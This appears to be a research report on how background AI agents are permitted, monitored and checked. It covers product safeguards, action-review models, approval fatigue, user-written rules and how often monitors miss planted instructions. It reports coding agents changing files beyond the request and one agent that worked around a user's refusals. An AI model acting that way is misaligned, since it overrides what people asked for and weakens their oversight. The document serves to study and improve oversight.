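| What it may read | Connected apps, earlier chats, location, and websites the user has signed in to | The apps the user connects, at the level of access they choose, and earlier conversations |
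| What it keeps | Browser data, including sign-in details, for later sessions | Details it has learned about the user, until they ask it to forget them |
| When it returns to the user | Before certain actions, such as sending messages, changing data, buying things or submitting forms | When something changes, and before sensitive actions such as sending email or buying things |

Spark has more explicit rules about when to start. A user can have up to 50 active schedules, see them all on one page, and pause or delete any of them. Muse relies more on its own judgment. In one of Meta's examples, someone saves a recipe video on Instagram and Muse turns it into a grocery list. Saving a video is a much weaker sign of wanting groceries than saying "add milk to the list", though an unwanted list is easy to ignore.

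Muse has a more distinctive control on its actions, a second agent called Sentinel that runs separately on the same virtual machine. Nothing Muse does reaches the internet unless Sentinel approves it. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) explains that Sentinel can allow an action, block it or refer it to the user. Muse also shows users a record of everything it has done and plans to do.

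Both descriptions come from the companies selling the products, and neither gives figures for how often the safeguards fail. Google warns that users who are offline when a scheduled task runs may not be able to stop an unintended action, and it advises against scheduling tasks that involve sensitive information. It also describes active supervision as the most important protection. But people schedule tasks largely to avoid supervising them, and a nightly search through family messages handles sensitive information without supervision.

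### Limits without a request

The limits on an agent's sensing, sources, access time and actions depend partly on what someone has just requested. A background run has no such request, so someone has to write the four limits down beforehand. It also needs separate time limits for how long the agent may run and how long its notes may be kept, because the notes can outlast its permission to run.

| Limit | Possible rule for the nightly milk check | Where it exists now |
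|---|---|---|
| A named trigger | Run at 2 a.m. and at no other time | Gemini Spark, ChatGPT and OpenClaw |
| Listed sources | Read only the family's group chat, and only the past day | Muse and Gemini Spark, mainly app by app |
| Separate memory | Start a fresh session and keep only the list entry and its source | An option in OpenClaw, for the session but not the source |
| An expiry date | Stop after 30 days unless someone renews it | Muse, for permissions |
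| A fresh request before consequential acts | Add milk to the list, but ask before ordering it | Muse and Gemini Spark |

Products already offer some version of each of these ideas, but the evidence that they work is limited. Zhang and colleagues propose separate sessions, source labels on memories, better visibility of background runs and stronger checks before an agent uses what it read in the background, but tested none of them. Ge did test an automated check on actions.

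#### A named trigger

A named trigger is easy to understand and to check afterwards. OpenAI's *Google app for ChatGPT data controls FAQ* describes tasks that start when the sender or subject of a Gmail message meets a condition. If the household's grocery store sends two emails a day, an agent triggered only by those emails runs twice a day instead of 48 times.

An agent that starts only on specified events misses anything nobody anticipated. A trigger for a store's emails won't catch a message from someone's father saying that he finished the milk. Strangers can also set off some event triggers. If the condition is a word in the subject line, anyone who uses that word can start a run. A stranger can't change when a timer goes off, so a timer may be safer for an agent with a lot of authority, even though it runs more often.

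#### Listed sources

A list of permitted sources limits how much misinformation an agent can see. An agent that reads only the family's chat would not have seen the posts in the experiment. In practice, the lists are often too coarse for that purpose. Meta lets people decide whether Muse may only read their email or also send it, but permission to read an inbox covers messages from strangers too. Axios reports that users can also set finer permissions within a service.

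Google restricts Spark's browsing to websites relevant to the task, but Gemini chooses which websites those are. Users can see afterwards which files Spark read or updated. This helps them find out what went wrong, but it comes too late to keep anything out of the agent's memory.

A short list of permissions reduces what an agent can do for its owner. Siegler's most impressive example is an agent connecting a question in one email thread to the answer in another. An agent allowed to read only one of those threads couldn't do that.

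#### Separate memory

OpenClaw's option to run each heartbeat in a fresh session comes closest to the remedy that the experiment suggests. OpenClaw estimates that this also cuts the text the model processes from about 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) per run to between 2,000 and 5,000. At 48 runs a day, the daily total falls from about 4.8 million tokens to between 96,000 and 240,000. The option has existed since at least April, but it is still off by default.

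A serious drawback of the fresh session is that it has no record of earlier conversations. If the household decided over dinner to switch to oat milk, the nightly check may add cow's milk. The agent can also still write in its long-term notes from a separate session unless the owner blocks that too. A better arrangement might let the background run read the household's preferences but send back only its result, labeled with the source. The owner could then see "milk, from Dad's message at 7:40 p.m." and decide whether to believe it.

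Companies have both limited and expanded what their agents carry between sessions or apps. The business version of Gemini Spark runs each task in a temporary virtual machine and carries no data from one session to the next, according to Duke University's *Meet Gemini Spark* (2026). The consumer version saves browser data for convenience. OpenAI's Dots share one memory between text messages and the ChatGPT app so that people don't have to repeat themselves, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). Because shared memory is pleasant to use, it is hard for a company to give it up over a risk most customers have never heard of.

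#### An expiry date

People forget about schedules. A check that runs every half hour runs 17,520 times in a year, whether or not anyone still wants it. With a 30-day expiry, a forgotten check would stop after 1,440 runs.

Axios reports that people can limit Muse's permissions to a task, a transaction or a period of time. According to Google's guide to Spark, users can pause and delete schedules, but the guide doesn't mention an end date for repeating ones. If someone turns Spark off and later back on, the paused schedules resume automatically. This is convenient after a short break, but after a year it restores permissions that the user may not remember giving.

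Renewals take effort too. A person with 50 schedules that each expire after 30 days would have to make about 600 renewal decisions a year, or nearly two a day. It would make more sense to set short expiry dates for checks that read private messages and long ones for a daily news summary.

Wang and colleagues note that false content in an agent's memory can keep influencing it long after the original source has disappeared. To limit this, an agent could keep what it reads in the background for only a week unless its owner confirms it. But it would then also forget true and useful information, such as the date of a school concert three months away.

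#### A fresh request before consequential acts

The most common of these limits is requiring the agent to ask before it acts. If it prepares an order at two in the morning, the order waits until someone approves it at breakfast. This delay hardly matters for milk, but it could remove the whole benefit of finding a cheap flight that sells out overnight.

Users of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission prompts, according to an Anthropic figure reported by Techlicious. The high rate could reflect mechanical approval, though most of the actions may have deserved approval. To avoid asking too often, Meta designed Muse to go ahead with lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorized, according to Axios.

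Software can do some of the work of checking an agent's actions. Ge had a second language model compare each action with the agent's original task before the action went ahead. On a set of 1,081 actions, five models caught at least 93% of those caused by planted instructions or corrupted reference material, but they generally did worse on those caused by malicious add-ons. When one model checked another's decisions, the pair caught about 92% of harmful actions and wrongly blocked between 1.9% and 6.7% of harmless ones.

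If each of 48 daily runs involved two harmless actions, a check with those error rates would block two to six of them a day, often when nobody was awake to overrule it. If one action in 100 were harmful, between two thirds and seven eighths of the blocks would be false alarms. A complete prototype, which also included restricted, expiring access tokens and a log of every action, caught 96% in a test of 100 cases. It typically added about a second, which hardly matters in the background. The test didn't measure how much the expiring tokens contributed, and Ge assumed attackers who knew nothing about the checking model.

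The check also needs a clear task to compare an action with, such as "Order two liters of milk." But one of OpenClaw's sample checklists includes looking for anything urgent in the owner's inboxes, and many actions could be consistent with that.

Human approval and Ge's check might not have helped in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. In all nine cases, the agent only had to recommend something or list some papers, so a rule about purchases and emails would never have applied. The harm would come later, when a person followed the advice. Similarly, when an agent leaves out a brand of milk because of a rumor, it takes no action that anyone would think to approve. To catch that mistake, the owner needs to learn that the agent left the brand out because of a message in the neighborhood chat.

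## Experiments on permission given in advance

Limits on an agent's task, such as a nightly check for milk, only help if someone writes sensible ones beforehand and the software follows them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested whether people can write such rules. People who wrote rules let through more unrequested actions than people who wrote none.

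### One day with a simulated assistant

Yan recruited US residents online in August 2026, left out anyone who worked in software, and analyzed the results of 113 people. Each spent about 11 minutes supervising an imaginary assistant through a day of travel. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond the tasks, which Yan calls overreach:

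- calling the airport to confirm the flight
- adding $12 travel insurance
- buying a $25 lounge pass
- permanently deleting an old work timesheet
- posting publicly about the trip
- reading recent bank transactions
- reading private messages

One group of 34 people approved or refused every action. For a second group of 44, a language model had already judged each action against the task. The model allowed eight actions and left ten for the participant to decide, including all seven cases of overreach. The remaining 35 people set their own rules before the day began, choosing "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" or "Never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five necessary actions, such as looking up the travel time, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

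| | Approve every action | Model review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the assistant asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Questions per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on permissions, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, people with their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked 14.5 points less than the model-review group (3.2 to 25.8), but this difference was no longer reliable after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. Nearly all the necessary actions went through in every group. The results did not support Yan's predictions that rules would save time compared with approving every action and would match people's earlier preferences better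 than model review. People felt about equally in control whichever design they used.

Participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow". Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead, only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Participants approved the other 133 when asked.

It isn't clear why people with rules said yes so often. They saw questions only in the categories they had set to "ask", so that approval rate leaves out anyone who had banned access to private data. This can't explain the main result, though, which covers all 245 overreach actions in the group. Perhaps people who had just written rules felt they had already dealt with the risk, but participants weren't asked for their reasons.

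"Overreach" is slightly harsh for some of these actions. Everyone in the rules group whom the assistant asked about calling the airport agreed to it, as did at least 84% in the other groups, and many travelers would welcome the call. Excluding that call, the approval rates are 61% for people with rules, 32% for those asked to approve every action and 40% for the model-review group, so the gap remains.

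Recruitment may also weaken the comparison, because 19 of the 35 people with rules came from a later round in which everyone got that design. In the first round alone, where assignment was random, the difference between having rules and approving every action was larger, at 25 points, but only 16 people in that round had rules.

### Why "ask" settles so little

Yan concludes that permission is a problem of getting people to commit as well as finding out what they want. The interface did reveal that most people wanted to decide case by case. But a rule can replace a later decision only if someone commits to an answer for cases they haven't seen yet, and choosing "ask" postpones that commitment.

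The broad categories made committing harder. A rule about spending covered both the ride, which the traveler needed, and the lounge pass, which nobody had requested, so neither "allow" nor "never" could permit one and block the other. But both actions in the private-data category were overreach, so "never" would have blocked nothing these participants needed. Only 10 of the 35 chose it, while 23 chose "ask", which was reasonable because they couldn't know what the assistant would try to read.

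People also hesitated to set rules when their views seemed firm. Before the task, everyone had judged two examples from each category. In 22 cases, a participant in the rules group answered "allow" to both or "never" to both, but set the matching rule in only 11. When the assistant later asked about 56 overreach actions that participants had said it should never take, they approved 24.

Yan suggests helping people choose narrower rules. For example, after someone approves several messages to the same person, the assistant could propose a rule for that recipient and keep asking about everyone else. It could also show which actions it would still ask about under a rule before someone chooses it.

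All of these participants were present to answer, but a user may be asleep when an agent acts. If "ask" had meant "wait until someone is there", only the 15 overreach actions under "allow" rules would have run overnight, or 6% of the total. That is much better protection than any of the three designs provided. But only half of the necessary actions (192 of 385) would have run, and each person would have woken up to about 11 questions. If they then answered as they did in the experiment, they would approve two thirds of the overreach they were asked about. An "ask" rule can therefore be a strong limit while the user is away, but much of its protection may be lost once the user returns and answers.

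### Predicting what someone would allow

Software could ask fewer questions by predicting the answers. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, from November 2025, tested this with 205 people recruited online, who imagined they were training a personal assistant. Each judged 20 scenarios in areas such as travel, health and finance. For each piece of data, they chose to always share it, share it this time, withhold it this time or never share it. A quarter of the scenarios included data that the task didn't need.

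The researchers then built a predictor that combined a language model, which read a person's earlier decisions, with a method that used the decisions of people who had answered similarly. It predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. On the 25.9% of requests where it was most confident, its accuracy was 94.4%, but the user would still have to decide the other three quarters.

About 69% of the decisions in the test data were to share, so a program that approved everything would have been right about 69% of the time. The predictor did slightly worse, at 66.9%, for someone with no earlier decisions. With decisions from one to four scenarios, its accuracy rose to 77.7%.

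The predictor granted 15.2% of the requests that people wanted to refuse. The rate was 23.3% in the social category, which included text messages and dating, and 28.6% for employment details and travel history. With payment details it was too strict, refusing 87.5% of the requests people would have allowed. Wrongly granting a request is more serious than wrongly refusing one, which only means that the user has to answer a question or a task goes unfinished, because nobody can take data back once an agent has shared it. If a background agent made one request a night that its owner would refuse, a predictor with the overall 15.2% error rate would grant about one a week.

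The test also excluded answers that applied only once, which made up more than half of people's decisions. The accuracy figures therefore cover only cases in which people were willing to give a lasting answer, not the "ask" cases that dominated Yan's experiment.

An accurate predictor would also repeat people's mistakes. Participants shared a piece of data 78% of the time when they wrongly believed the task needed it, compared with 38% when they recognized that it didn't. A predictor trained on these answers would learn to overshare whenever an agent made an unnecessary request sound necessary.

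### What an agent may do and what the user asked for

Programmers have more experience with working agents than most people because coding agents edit files and run commands on their computers. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change a single project, but the agent changed others too. Another gave an agent full permission and found that it had created extra files and edited the project's introductory document. Neither agent broke a permission, but both did much more than the user had asked. Salerno and colleagues argue that permission systems should distinguish what an agent can reach from what the user has asked it to do. For example, an agent that is allowed to edit the shopping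 list hasn't necessarily been asked to delete everything the household hasn't bought lately.

A refusal can be just as ambiguous. One interviewee turned down several of an agent's requests, and the agent then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Someone who won't let an agent open a file of passwords may mean only that file, or anything that requires a password. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting people say which they mean. This matters more when an agent works in the background, where it may have hours to find an alternative before anyone notices.

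They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since people may just be tired or in a hurry. The 2025 predictor learned from answers to scenarios, but a commercial version would probably learn from clicks during a working day.

### Approval fatigue

People who have to approve many actions tend to stop reading the requests. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% of practitioners said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved requests by default. Time pressure, fatigue or too much information sometimes led 42.1% to skip or cut back on reading the agent's reasoning. Still, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions.

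People may overestimate how closely they read permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers used the company's programming agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. A model that Anthropic uses to review actions blocked 89% of the same commands.

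Anthropic published these results to justify making model review the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and people might check a command more carefully if it could delete their own work. But low stakes don't obviously explain why the testers refused less often as they received more requests.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of the agent's permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it proposes before starting a task. People may reject a plan only because they want a better one, so the two figures don't measure the same kind of vigilance. They do suggest that people engage more when asked about a whole task than about a single step.

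Fatigue can also lead people to give too much permission in advance. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that allowed some commands without asking. Many of these rules covered entire programming languages, which lets the agent run almost anything. These programmers had faced real interruptions, unlike Yan's participants, who answered a few sample questions and then wrote rules that covered too few cases.

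Such shortcuts also appear in reports of real damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of them, and requests that didn't make an action's effects clear contributed to 31. Nobody can tell from these reports how often either problem occurs, because the number of actions that went well is unknown.

Clearer permission requests would help reviewers. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 proposed actions each, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, the user has told an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor "report.csv", which looks harmless unless the reviewer knows the agent built it from the raw invoices.

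| What the request showed | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's overall consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

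The improvement in the last row could be due to chance, as the adjusted difference was 7.9 points with an interval that included zero. The larger drop came from giving people more information, including the user's original request, which lets them check whether an action fits the task. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 67.3% of practitioners were less likely to grant a request that didn't match the task. However, the fuller requests took at least twice as long to answer as the short ones, so an agent would have to make fewer of them. Even with the best version, people still approved about a quarter of the unsafe actions.

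### Enforcement by code and by a model

A household might give its agent two rules: "Never place an order at night" and "Order milk only if we've really run out". Ordinary code can enforce the first rule. A program between the agent and the grocery account refuses every order between certain hours, regardless of what the agent has read or how good its reasons sound.

The second rule requires judgment. A language model could read the family's messages and decide whether "the milk's nearly gone" is enough. It can interpret rules that nobody could write as precise code, but it may misread the messages, reach different answers on different nights or act on a misleading text. Code, on the other hand, can't detect a foolish action that stays within the limits.

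In practice, code that enforces rules often relies on a model to determine what a rule covers. Separately from the experiment, Yan also built a working permission system in which a program enforced the rules but a language model sorted the agent's tools into categories. In a simulation of "never" rules, the system failed to stop 14% of the tools that a rule should have covered, and stopped 4% that it shouldn't have. These errors occurred because the model had put some tools in the wrong categories, although the program applied the rules correctly.

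Michael and Roesner also compared how the five commercial agents they tested derived and enforced permissions. They couldn't inspect the companies' code, so the table reflects what they saw as users.

| Agent | How it derived permission | How it enforced it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | A setting for each tool, but sometimes a model's reading of the request | Fixed checks, the user's approval or a model's judgment |
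| Claude Cowork | The user's choices, such as access to a folder | The user's approval; otherwise it relied on the agent to comply |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | The user's answer to each request | The user's approval |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | No permission settings | No check that the user could control |
| Codex | The user's answers, or a setting for the whole session | The user's approval, or a model if the user turned this on |

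Users often had to choose between answering many questions and trusting a model they could barely control. In Codex, for instance, they could turn model review on or off only for a whole session, so they couldn't let the model review file reads while they kept approving deletions themselves. In Cowork, users couldn't withdraw access to a folder once they had granted it, a problem that matters for any standing permission. New sessions started without the access, but a reopened session still had it.

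Of the 21 research designs that Michael and Roesner reviewed, 12 enforced rules without leaving the decision to a model. Only six of the 21 clearly let people change or withdraw permissions later, while most of the commercial agents allowed this to some extent.

These products have since changed. On October 22, 2026, Anthropic said that model review would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its individual and team plans. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the programming version combines code with a model:

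1. Fixed rules let harmless actions through, such as reading files or editing them inside the project.
2. A model judges everything else. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the material it has read, so neither can talk the model into a bad decision.
3. If the model blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task.

In an earlier test, this system blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed about nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone dangerously beyond what someone wanted. In most of the misses that the company examined, the model had recognized the danger but wrongly decided that the user had consented to it. For example, it could take a general request to clean something up as permission for a drastic step the user hadn't mentioned. Code can't judge how far a request extends, which is a good reason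 to use a model, but the model failed most often at this judgment.

### Permission while the user is away

None of these studies measured how well permissions work when an agent acts for hours without anyone watching. Yan's participants answered questions as they came up, the people in the prediction study judged written scenarios, and Anthropic's testers sat at their computers. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 40.2% of respondents said they let agents run with little active monitoring, but the researchers didn't check what those agents did.

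The experiments were also short. Yan's took about 11 minutes and the prediction study about 18, while a standing permission may last for months, long enough for the person who gave it to forget it. No participant risked their own money or messages. Most participants were online volunteers or programmers, and each decided alone. A household's rules affect everyone whose messages the agent reads, so an experiment with families could easily produce different results.

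Within those limits, standing rules are best supported where people already have firm views that code can enforce. Among the practitioners, 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% would never give it full control of the computer. Almost all (98.1%) were more willing to let it read than to grant other kinds of access. Limiting the nightly check to the family's group chat would be a rule of this kind. The evidence is much weaker for broad rules such as "allow spending", which people either avoid or make too generous.

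Questions an agent asks during a run work better when they are few and restate the user's original goal. An agent running in the background has to save its questions for later or do without answers. Anthropic's programming agent hands over to a person after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session. If nobody can respond, it ends the run rather than treating silence as consent, which may waste a night's work.

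Reviewing an agent's actions afterward has the least evidence behind it. About half of the practitioners (52.3%) said they checked an agent's work once it had finished, and 57.9% wanted a permanent record of what it had done. But none of these studies tested how many mistakes such a check would catch, and in the 2022 simulation of a voice assistant, only a minority opened the review screen. Review also helps only if the action can be reversed, which is possible for an item added to a shopping list but not for a sent message.
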